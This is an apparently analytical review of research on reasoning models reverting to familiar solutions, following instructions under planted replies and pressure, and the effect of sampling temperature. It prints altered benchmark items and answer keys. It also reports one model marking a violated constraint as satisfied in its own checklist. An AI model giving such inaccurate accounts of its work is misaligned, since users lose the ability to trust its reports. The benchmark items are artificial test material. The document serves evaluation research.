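In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 in the twelfth month. The altered version makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so there are no births and the number stays at one pair every month. A model without long reasoning answered that the population stays constant. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as "temporarily infertile", and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

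For the maths problems, a language model proposed five variants of each of 220 originals. A second model removed variants that were invalid or had the same answer as the original, and a person with mathematical training checked the rest. Only 84 of the 1,100 variants remained.

### Results with reasoning on and off

Jang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question from each model. The simplest of their measures, pass@1, is the average share of correct answers. Each of the first four rows below compares a single model with reasoning off and on. Each of the last two compares an ordinary model with a related reasoning model.

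| Model | Puzzles | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% → 38.0% | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% → 37.2% | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% → 52.8% | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% → 65.6% | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.0% → 50.6% | 45.6% → 39.7% | 47.0% → 38.0% |
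| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 30.2% → 38.4% | 45.8% → 42.5% | 40.9% → 34.8% |

Reasoning greatly lowered the puzzle scores of both Qwen3 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, and was associated with a higher score for QwQ-32B. The maths results are less certain because their margins of error are roughly 5 to 8 percentage points either way, and only the two Qwen3 models fell by clearly more than that. The puzzle margins are narrower, at about 4 points, but the 80 questions are built on ten puzzles, so they are not independent tests.

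These losses don't seem to come from an inability to do the logic. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made trivial versions of famous puzzles and found that models often failed them, even when they could solve differently worded problems with the same logic.

The ReasoningTrap paper does not give a temperature in its main text or appendix. Greedy decoding would have made the 16 answers to a question nearly identical, leaving little reason to draw so many. The failures therefore probably occurred under random sampling, which would mean that they don't require greedy decoding. It is unknown whether a different temperature would have changed how often they occurred.

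### Counting only the answers that took in the condition

A wrong answer could also mean that the model misread the question. Jang and colleagues tried to separate misreading from reversion with a second measure, p-pass@1. It counts only answers whose working shows that the model took in the changed condition:

$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\text{correct answers that took in the condition}}{\text{all answers that took in the condition}}.$$

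P-pass@1 is the share of correct answers among those in which the model understood the condition. If it understood the condition in 12 of 16 answers and six of those were correct, p-pass@1 would be 50%. On the puzzles, reasoning raised the share of answers in which Qwen3-235B understood the condition from 86% to 97%, but p-pass@1 fell from 74% to 38%. On this measure, the model was more likely to depart from the question after understanding it when it reasoned first.

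The measure is less reliable than it looks, though. A small language model made the judgement by checking whether the first 15 paragraphs of working resembled any part of the correct solution. An ordinary model's whole answer may fit within 15 paragraphs, so the judge would be partly selecting answers that were already right, whereas a reasoning model may have only started its working by that point.

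The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Sky-T1 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B, gave more correct answers on altered AIME than the ordinary model (52.2% and 48.9%, against 45.8%) but had lower p-pass@1 scores (56.6% and 53.3%, against 59.1%). The finding that ordinary models usually do better therefore depends partly on the measure. The large puzzle losses for Qwen3 and Claude appear on both measures.

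### How the familiar solution returns

Jang and colleagues also measured how much of the working resembled the solution to the original problem. They split it into $p$ paragraphs and turned each one, $r_i$, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared it with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one, using cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two such lists match. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original:

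$$S = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\big[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\big].$$

Each paragraph adds 1 to the sum if it is closer to the original solution and 0 otherwise. If 9 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original, the ratio is 45%.

Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, their reasoning became more similar to the original solution as it went on. This is consistent with a familiar solution gradually taking over, but a paragraph that mentions the familiar solution only to reject it may also count as contaminated. Wrong answers would also tend to resemble the wrong solution whatever caused the error.

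Jang and colleagues identify three ways this happens in the models' written reasoning. In "interpretation overload", the model switches between several interpretations of a plain condition. In "input distrust", it concludes that the user has made a typing or translation error. One model did this with a puzzle explicitly described as not being a Tower of Hanoi problem (the classic puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs). In "partial instruction attention", the model uses only some of the conditions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

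### Whether the model is right to suspect a mistake

Treating an odd detail in a famous problem as a mistake is often reasonable. The user may well have copied the problem wrongly, and a helpful assistant might answer the question they probably meant. A condition that makes a competition problem trivial is especially suspicious. This justification is much weaker when the user has plainly said that the change is deliberate, as in the Tower of Hanoi case. Even when an error is likely, the model could answer the question as written and note the possible error.

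Jang and colleagues tested the defence by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. They tried three versions of this hint, one for each of the patterns above, with four answers per question. On altered AIME, the score rose from 29.6% to 42.7%, 37.5% or 36.0%, depending on the hint. The model scored 43.4% with reasoning off, so the best hint recovered nearly all of the loss from reasoning. On altered MATH500, the hints raised the score from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5%, still below the 47.1% the model scored without reasoning.

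Jang and colleagues emphasise that the model kept falling back on familiar patterns despite the hints. The figures also support a more favourable reading, in which a good part of the loss on AIME came from the model suspecting errors in the problems. It is unclear how large a part, because the margins of error are about 8 points either way and the hints both ruled out errors and repeated the demand to follow instructions.

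Some of the supposed failures may also be correct answers. The paper prints six of its altered maths problems as samples, and three are faulty. One asks for every real $x$ that satisfies

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1}=2.$$

The answer key accepts 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. A model that correctly answered "3" would lose the mark.

The second problem places the integers from 1 to 9 in the expression $(abc - def)/(ghi)$, requires the first six to be consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value. The key gives 1/36. But using the numbers 1 to 6 in the top line gives a smaller one:

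$$\frac{2\cdot3\cdot5 - 1\cdot4\cdot6}{7\cdot8\cdot9} = \frac{6}{504} = \frac{1}{84}.$$

The third problem is to find the least value of a sum, but one term can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, so no least value exists. If such faults are common in the full set, they would penalise careful working and make reasoning look worse than it is. Six samples are too few to estimate how common they are. The puzzles are probably better evidence because their answers are simpler.

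### Stopping the reasoning early

If long working lets a familiar solution take over, cutting it short should help. Jang and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason up to a token limit, then inserted a sentence saying that time was short and it had to answer. They did this for the altered AIME problems and for the originals:

| Reasoning allowed | Altered AIME | Original AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
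| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

The shortest limit gave the best result on the altered problems and by far the worst on the originals. Many of the changes make a problem much easier. One of the construction prompts, for instance, reduces a calculation about 12-sided figures to one about a triangle. A model that solves the problem as changed needs little working, and more time mainly gives it a chance to revert to the harder problem. But users can't set the right limit without already knowing which kind of problem they have.

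Shorter reasoning did not help every model. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 19.1% on altered AIME at its low effort setting, 25.0% at medium and 22.8% at high. On altered MATH500, it improved from 26.5% at low to 38.5% at high.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) reused ReasoningTrap after removing ambiguous items. They stopped three small reasoning models whenever a sudden change in internal state coincided with a next-token probability above 0.9. On the altered maths problems, accuracy fell from 48.1% to 33.1% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 46.5% to 43.9% for a smaller one, but stayed at 56.5% for Qwen3-4B.

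The two results are compatible because the stopping rules differ. A fixed limit cuts off any reasoning past that point. Lee and colleagues suggest that a rule based on confidence may stop the model when it is most certain of a familiar but wrong solution. They raised accuracy on the altered maths by 2 to 7 percentage points by letting the model continue and inserting text that prompted it to reconsider its direction or break out of a loop.

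*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* offers some support for the direction of the Qwen3-32B result. It studies tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy and reports that some models rely too heavily on how a problem is framed.

### Tests on newer models

Reasoning looks more helpful in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026). They tested eight pairs of models, with and without reasoning, on 50 textbook probability exercises and 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. Average accuracy was 96% on the exercises and 59% on the misleading problems. Reasoning raised the scores of nearly every model, especially on the misleading problems, where the best score was 84%, from ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning on.

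One problem reverses the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant hoping to win a car picks one of three doors, the host opens another to show a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, and the contestant wants the golden sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, randomly picks an unchosen door with a sheep behind it and opens it, revealing the ordinary sheep.

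The contestant's first door hid each of the three things with probability 1/3. If it hides the golden sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host revealed the ordinary sheep with probability 1/2. If it hid the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it. The chance that the first door hides the golden sheep is therefore

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/6} = \frac{2}{3},$$

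and the contestant should stay. Several models still gave the famous answer, "switch". Avena and colleagues don't say which, so this case shows that reversion persists without showing whether reasoning reduces it.

Fascendini and colleagues tested nine models on altered riddles and found large differences between newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 got 97.7% of the genuine riddles right but only 34.6% of the altered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.0% and 86.0%. Unlike both models, people did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick where there was none.

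Fascendini and colleagues meant to exclude extended reasoning from those results, and their prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. But they explicitly switched reasoning off only for Qwen3.5 and used default settings for the other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro normally reasons before it answers, so hidden reasoning may have contributed to its score. The obvious next test is to repeat the experiment with reasoning on and off.

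A model can also identify a problem without acting on it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests that look like ordinary planning questions but contain a practical impossibility. The title refers to a simpler example in which the user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Models often recommend walking, which leaves the car at home.

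Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases, while GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%. In another 21.7%, GPT-5.5 pointed out the problem but carried out the impossible task anyway. Such failures happen less often in everyday use than in this test, where Wu and colleagues kept rewriting requests until a strong model failed. The requirement is also unstated, so this failure is related to breaking a user's explicit condition but not the same. It still resembles the rabbit example, in which the model noticed the infertility and then explained it away.

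Reasoning appears to have a small overall effect on how well models follow routine instructions. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Reasoning lowered the pass rate by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Models got better at constraints that need planning, such as counts across a whole text, and worse at those that need an exact local form. Changes in the length of the final answer caused part of that decline.

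In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) found that reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary ones on simple problems. However, their scores still varied strongly between versions of a problem with the same structure and difficulty.

### The first words of the reasoning

A mistaken assumption early in a model's reasoning can affect all the steps that follow. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that 89% of failures on a selected set of maths problems contained such an assumption, and that results improved when the model restarted from a point before it. The 89% figure is probably too high, because the language model used to find these assumptions was given the correct answer and told to identify exactly one assumption.

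The first word of a model's reasoning can affect whether it works at length or goes straight to a solution. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's larger ones. They forced the reasoning to begin with a particular word and let the model continue at a temperature of 0.6, as DeepSeek recommends. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" usually led to long reasoning with checks and changes of direction, while "To" led to a short, direct solution. The choice of opening changed accuracy on maths benchmarks by up to 20% and the length of the reasoning by a factor of up to 5.8.

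One of their tests changes a familiar premise by asking for sums in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6. In 66 + 50, the right-hand digits add up to 6. The left-hand digits add up to eleven, which is one seven and four left over, so the model should write 4 and carry 1, giving 146.

One model had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. When it chose its own opening, it worked out the 4 and the carried 1 correctly but answered 116, which is the sum in ordinary decimal arithmetic. This could be a coincidence, but it looks very much like the model reverted to decimal at the last step. When the working began with "Okay", the same model solved the problem in two ways, checked that they agreed, and correctly answered 146. Across the base-7 questions, openings of this kind improved performance by up to 60%.

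The same opening, "Okay", led to errors on simple facts. When asked for the capital of Greece, a smaller model answered "Athens" if its reasoning began with "The", but its reasoning led to Thessaloniki if it began with "Okay". Longer reasoning therefore helped when the user had changed the rules of arithmetic and hurt when the remembered answer was right.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to training examples that show one successful approach without explaining why it was chosen over others. They tested this with chains of equations in which the model had to choose between two starting branches, only one of which led to the target variable. After training on correct solutions alone, the models became highly confident in their first step whether it was right or wrong. When the training solutions also gave a reason for the choice, repeated attempts continued to find the right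 answer.

At temperature zero, greedy decoding starts every attempt at a given question with the same word, and so usually with the same approach. Sampling can vary the opening, but an ordinary change of temperature will rarely do so if the model gives one first step nearly all the probability.

Using two small models and a set of school maths problems, Nguyen and colleagues compared higher temperatures with a more direct method, which picks the first token at random from the eight most likely and then decodes as usual. Early in training, one of the models solved 73% of the problems at least once in eight attempts with varied first tokens, compared with 62% at a temperature of 1.3 and 23% at 1.6. By the end of training, the three figures were 73%, 72% and 71%. Single attempts were still less accurate at the higher temperature, with 35% correct at 1.6 compared with 42% with varied first tokens.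 A high temperature adds a risk of error at every later step, which randomising only the first token avoids.

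## What changes when only the temperature changes

When researchers repeat the same prompts at different temperatures, instruction following usually changes only slightly, and the direction varies. These are the most direct tests of temperature, but none of the ones below checks, at both temperature zero and higher settings, whether a model falls back on a habit from training that the user has banned. The closest comparison is still Rana's, in which greedy answers contained a forbidden word only slightly more often than random samples did, and it covers a single small model.

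### An instruction against planted replies

Every conversation in Camassa and Shiller's study follows the pattern of their "USA" and "EU" test. It starts with an instruction, continues with 1 to 50 planted replies that go against it, and ends with a new question that the model answers itself. The main experiment used greedy decoding, with 35 sets of questions at each of 12 conversation lengths for every model and instruction.

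Five of the 16 instructions require a fixed phrase. Eight set a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the planted replies translate into French, or answering in JavaScript when the planted code is in Python. The other three are for follow-up tests.

Averaged over all lengths, the 13 models followed the fixed-phrase instructions 27% of the time and the task instructions 43% of the time. A single planted reply lowered the fixed-phrase rate to 50% or less for four of the models, including GPT-5.2, but Llama 3.3 70B still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 planted replies. General ability, as measured by a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, did not predict how well a model kept to a fixed phrase.

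Models kept following the instruction longer when it agreed with their training. On average, they followed the instruction to write "I love being helpful" 32% of the time and "I hate being helpful" 18% of the time. For "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat", the figures were 33% and 23%. A few models account for most of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest, at 81 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 28 and GPT-5.2 at 22. Eight models had gaps of 4 points or less, but several followed almost none or almost all of the instructions, which left little room for a gap.

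This is the part of the experiment closest to reversion, since a model told to write "I hate being helpful" has to go against what its training favours. But the planted replies all read "I love being helpful", so the conversation and the training both favoured that answer. The gap also did not hold reliably in longer answers. When models were told to work a liking or a dislike of being helpful into ordinary replies, Claude Opus 4.6's gap shrank to 1 point, and Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking.

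A pattern seems to influence models less when the replies vary. In the follow-up tests, three models averaged 39% with a fixed phrase and 43% when they had to classify each question, in one word, as science or humanities. They averaged 69% when they had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal, and 57% when they had to write about a random geographical topic. Llama 3.3 70B instead fell from 99% with a fixed phrase to 73% and 51%. For most models, a test built on one repeated word may exaggerate how easily a pattern overrides an instruction in ordinary conversation.

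Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without reasoning, and both did much better with it. With fixed phrases, GPT-5.2 improved from 17% to 64% and Hermes-4 70B from 2% to 68%. On the tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 from 4% to 60%.

In one of the remaining failures, Hermes-4 identified "USA" as the required reply but then output "EU". In another, the user had asked for Russian, but Hermes-4 treated the French replies as evidence of what the user really wanted. Some models in Jang and colleagues' experiments similarly treated a changed condition as a typing error.

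### The same instructions at temperature 1

All those results come from greedy decoding. To check whether that mattered, Camassa and Shiller also ran six of the models at $T = 1$, with 15 sets of questions instead of 35. These are the average rates at which the models followed the instruction. The last column is calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
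| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 96% | −3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 52% | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 26% | −15 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 17% | −9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 7% | −1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 3% | +1 |
| Mean | 38% | 34% | −5 |

Five of the six models followed the instruction less often at $T = 1$. If temperature made no difference on average, a mean shift at least this large would occur about 11% of the time (p = 0.11). Camassa and Shiller call the effect of temperature negligible for all six models.

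Six models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the mean change, calculated from the six differences, runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 1.5, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one large enough to matter. The test also concerns only the average and treats each model as a single observation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more than a third of its compliance, and with hundreds of trials at each temperature, a change that large in one model is unlikely to be chance.

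If anything, these results favour the view that low temperature protects constraints. The arithmetic for two competing answers shows how this could happen even in a model that mostly fails. Suppose the phrase the user asked for ranked first in 41% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trials, with an average probability of only 60%, and had a probability of 2% in the rest. Greedy decoding would follow the instruction 41% of the time. Sampling at $T = 1$ would follow it

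$$0.41 \times 0.60 + 0.59 \times 0.02 \approx 0.26$$

of the time, which is the rate in the table. In this example the instruction wins narrowly and loses heavily, so random sampling mostly turns successes into failures. Camassa and Shiller did not measure these probabilities, so this is only one possible explanation.

The comparison may also involve a change in reasoning settings. GPT-5.2's figure at $T = 0$ comes from the version with reasoning. If its runs at $T = 1$ had reasoning switched off, the near-perfect match in the table is a coincidence, and the like-for-like change is a rise from 10% or 17% to 52%. The paper gives both lower figures for the version without reasoning. Leaving GPT-5.2 out barely changes the average, which still falls by about 5 points.

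Part of the change could also come from a different mix of short and long conversations, because compliance depends heavily on length. Camassa and Shiller used fewer conversation lengths in a related test at $T = 1$ than in the main experiment, and they may have done the same here.

The ranking of the models is more reliable, since the six averages come in the same order at temperature zero and at $T = 1$. The paper gives the correlation as 0.84 in one place and 0.99 in another. However, a test at temperature zero alone would have overstated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows the instruction at $T = 1$.

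Changes to the prompt often mattered more than the temperature did. In the related test, all at $T = 1$, the user explained that the replies were planted and told the model to return to the instruction once they stopped. This raised the rate of following the "USA" instruction from 14% to 54% for Gemma-3 12B and from 8% to 35% for Gemma-3 27B, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute that fall to the small number of trials, though it seems too large for chance. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict its own behaviour before the last question lowered its rate from 41% to 14%, about as low as the rates of most models that usually copied the pattern.

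These results don't transfer directly to habits from training, because the planted pattern comes from the conversation. The margin between following the habit and following the instruction may be quite different when the habit is a remembered fact or a library the model usually picks. Camassa and Shiller report only each model's average, but separate temperature results for instructions that agree with training and instructions that oppose it would have addressed the question more directly.

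### Real documents and their fictitious twins

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) studied knowledge that comes from training. They collected 100 short texts on well-known subjects, mostly the introductions to Wikipedia articles, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text by replacing names, dates and numbers with invented ones.

The replacements follow rules so that each question still needs the same steps. Events must stay in order, and if a text lists fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. In one fictitious text, a country called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and a "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" is formed in 1949. One question is how many years passed between the two events. A model can't recall the answer, because the events are invented, but it can still subtract 1938 from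 1949.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts, with overall losses of 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The models lost more, between 6.5 and 8.1 points on average, on questions that needed reasoning and whose right answer changed with the invented details. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model, had the largest loss in the study, 15.7 points, on questions that required an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates.

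To check whether the models were giving the remembered answer instead of reading the text, Tighidet and colleagues compared each wrong answer with the answer to the original question. On the reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched, depending on the model. Replacing every name might have removed whatever would trigger the memory, so they also ran a test that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. For the four models in that test, the share was still between 2.0% and 3.2%.

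Familiar material therefore helped the models in some way other than by supplying the answer. A model may keep track of well-known people and places more easily, or recognise how the events in a familiar text fit together, but the study does not show which. For one model, Tighidet and colleagues could count how often the names appeared in its training data, and they found no clear link between that frequency and the loss of accuracy.

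Texts that mixed real and invented details were often slightly harder for the models than fully invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was lowest, at 91.9%, when 80% of the details were invented. Six of the seven models that Tighidet and colleagues tested on mixed texts showed a similar dip, but their accuracy rose by less than 1 point when every detail was invented, so the evidence that conflicting knowledge adds difficulty is weak.

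The main results came from greedy decoding. For two models, Tighidet and colleagues also tried temperatures of 0.5 and 1, averaging three runs at each. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the gap.

| Model | Temperature | Real texts | Fictitious texts | Gap in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0 | 69.7% | 66.5% | 3.19 | 1.35 to 5.02 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 69.4% | 66.0% | 3.40 | 1.62 to 5.16 |
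| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1 | 68.8% | 65.3% | 3.48 | 1.69 to 5.27 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 91.7% | 88.8% | 2.88 | 1.43 to 4.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 91.6% | 88.7% | 2.92 | 1.52 to 4.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 91.0% | 88.1% | 2.94 | 1.54 to 4.37 |

Compared with greedy decoding, the higher temperatures widened the gap by only 0.03 to 0.29 points, and none of these changes is distinguishable from zero. In the paper's main results, also from greedy decoding, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct has a gap of 2.83 points instead of 3.19. That 0.36-point difference between two greedy figures is larger than the difference between greedy decoding and sampling at $T = 1$.

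This is good evidence that greedy decoding did not cause the advantage of familiar material in these two models. Tighidet and colleagues correctly add that it doesn't prove the gap is the same at every temperature.

We can learn much less about disobedience from this comparison. The prompt told models to use only the document and no outside knowledge, so answering a question about a fictitious text with the original fact would break a user's rule. But nearly all of the gap comes from errors like miscounting the years between two unfamiliar events, which break no rule. Tighidet and colleagues don't report how often wrong answers matched the original fact at the higher temperatures.

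Temperature could also have a large relative effect on how often the model reverts to a remembered fact without noticeably changing the gap in the table. On the reasoning questions, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gave the original fact about 40 times in its 12,000 answers to the fictitious versions. If a different temperature doubled that number, and the added reversions replaced correct answers, the gap would grow by only about 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error.

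### Research plans under pressure

A user's requests can also conflict with each other. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 briefs for scientific studies, each with five to eight hard constraints and several banned moves. One brief is for a study of vaccine hesitancy and measles outbreaks in American counties, and excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents.

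The models wrote a proposal and revised it over six turns. In the pressure condition, the user asked them to make the study more novel, strengthen its design and add another component. In a neutral condition, the user only wrote "Continue" before asking for the final version. A third condition kept the pressure but paused twice so the model could reflect on the brief. The models also had standing instructions to refuse any refinement that would violate a hard constraint, so the later requests did not cancel the earlier rules.

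After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model to restate the constraints in the copy, so the question and answer never entered the main conversation. A run counted as a failure if the model could still restate at least 80% of the brief's rules but another language model judged that its final proposal did not fully respect every hard constraint. The brief stayed in the conversation throughout, so the restatement shows only that the model could still find and repeat the rules.

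In the measles example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 residents instead of 10,000 in both its first and final checklists, and marked the constraint as satisfied. When asked to restate the brief after the fifth turn, it gave the correct figure, which shows that a model can repeat a constraint accurately and still break it. The model failed to follow the user, but this isn't a clear case of reversion because nothing suggests that 1,000 was a habit from training.

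With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, failure rates under pressure ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Most models ran at a temperature of 0.7, but the Gemini models ran at 1, as their developer recommends. To check whether this mattered, Kruthof repeated the Flash-Lite runs at 0.7, with 76 runs in each condition. The intervals below are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the numbers of runs, assuming the runs are independent.

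| Later turns | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | Change from 0.7 to 1 | Interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 23.7% | 27.6% | +4 points | −10 to +18 |
| Pressure | 82.9% | 76.3% | −7 points | −19 to +6 |
| Pressure with pauses to reflect | 59.2% | 72.4% | +13 points | −2 to +28 |

Flash-Lite failed more often at the lower temperature under plain pressure and less often in the other two conditions. Across all three conditions combined, it failed 55% of the time at 0.7 and 59% at 1. Kruthof concludes that temperature does not explain the failures under pressure, which is reasonable because they were very common at both settings.

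An experiment of this size could miss a smaller effect of temperature, since the true difference under pressure would have to be about 18 points for it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment also has no runs at temperature zero, and sampling at 0.7 still involves plenty of randomness. If a model choosing between two options gives the forbidden one a 60% probability at temperature 1, it would pick that option 64% of the time at 0.7 and every time with greedy decoding.

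As with the planted replies, what the user wrote made more difference than temperature did. At $T = 1$, moving from the neutral condition to pressure raised Flash-Lite's failure rate by 49 percentage points. At $T = 0.7$, the failure rate was 82.9% when the user asked for a more novel study and 50.0% when the user asked for a more rigorous one, although that comparison has only 38 runs with the rigorous wording.

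The choice of judge also affected the measured failure rate more than the temperature did. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the failure rate under pressure for the same Flash-Lite runs at $T = 1$ was 96.1%, about 20 points higher than with Claude Opus 4.6.

These percentages also overstate how serious most of the failures were. A run fails if even one constraint is "stretched", and in 91% of the failures under pressure across all models, Opus found nothing worse. Human raters, however, were stricter about outright violations, finding at least one in 15 (37%) of the 41 pressure runs they examined from several models. A temperature comparison could look quite different if it were based on outright violations and people checked the results.

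### Sweeps over many temperatures

Comparing only two temperatures can miss a best or worst setting between them. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, Jiang (2025) used FollowBench to test how well four models follow instructions across a wider range of temperatures, including greedy decoding. FollowBench has 820 instructions, many of which start from a simple request and add one constraint at a time. For example, a request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films from before 1990.

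The models in Jiang's main experiments all date from 2023, so their scores are out of date. With greedy decoding, a GPT-4 model followed the whole instruction 85% of the time when it had one constraint and 62% of the time when it had five. In Jiang's temperature test, middle temperatures seemed to give the best results. Jiang suggests that a little variety helps a model handle complicated instructions, while too much makes it stray from them.

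It is plausible that an intermediate temperature works best, as in the earlier example of a long output with one step that favours the forbidden choice. But Jiang did not test whether something similar was happening, and the discussion doesn't include the size or uncertainty of the differences.

Chance can also produce such a pattern. If a researcher tries five temperatures that are equally good, one of the three middle settings will come out best 60% of the time. With four independent models, all four would do best at a middle setting about 13% of the time. Since the models answered the same instructions, their results would not be fully independent.

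FollowBench also mixes very different constraints, including style, output format and background information about the user's situation. Few of them seem likely to conflict with a strong learned pattern. The request for older Chinese films tests whether the model applies two filters at once, and a wrong answer may mean that the model doesn't know when a film came out.

Researchers have also varied temperature on tests of problem solving, with mixed results. Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models multiple-choice questions in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* and found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no statistically significant effect. Those models are old, and randomness can disrupt little when the model only has to choose among a few labelled options.

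*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) covers six newer models at 12 temperatures from 0 to 1. Two Gemma 4 models barely changed on its engineering tasks. Without reasoning, the others did worse at higher temperatures, and ministral-3, the weakest of the six, fell from 54% to 42%. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b improved at higher temperatures.

These tests include no user constraint that conflicts with a model's habits, but they matter for anyone designing a test that does. Suppose a benchmark gives credit only for programs that both work and avoid a banned library. If a higher temperature makes a model like ministral-3 write more faulty programs, its score will fall even if it uses the banned library as often as before. A reasoning model's score could rise for the opposite reason, because it writes fewer faulty programs at the higher temperature.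 A temperature comparison therefore needs separate counts of wrong answers and broken rules, and ideally a baseline without the rule at each temperature.

### The evidence by type of conflict

The table sets out the four comparisons that involve instructions or remembered facts. All changes run from the lower temperature to the higher one.

| Source | What varied | Effect | Uncertainty | Type of conflict |
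|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camassa and Shiller | T = 0 and 1, six models | Models followed the instruction 5 points less often on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 15 points less often | 95% interval for the average: −11 to +1.5 points; GPT-5.2's runs may also differ in reasoning | An instruction against planted replies |
| Tighidet and colleagues | T = 0, 0.5 and 1, two models | The advantage of familiar texts grew by 0.03 to 0.29 points | No change distinguishable from zero | Mostly none: help from familiar material, with few cases of a remembered answer replacing the text's |
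| Kruthof | T = 0.7 and 1, one model | Failures fell by 7 points under pressure, and rose by 13 with pauses to reflect and by 4 in the neutral condition | All three approximate intervals include zero; no run at T = 0 | Earlier constraints against the user's later requests |
| Jiang | A range of temperatures from 0 upwards, four models | Middle settings seemed best | No sizes or margins in the discussion | Several constraints at once, not chosen to oppose a habit |

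## Decoding methods that do shift the balance towards the prompt

Changing the temperature made little consistent difference in those comparisons, and it cannot change which token ranks first. Other decoding methods can change the ranking, either by exaggerating the difference between the model's scores with and without the user's constraint or by making forbidden words impossible to choose. Either approach can make greedy decoding follow the constraint where it would otherwise have given the familiar answer.

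### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding to make models rely more on the text in their prompt, which can be a document or an instruction. At each step, the model computes the next-token probabilities twice, once with that text and once without it. The decoder then multiplies each token's probability by a power of the ratio between the two:

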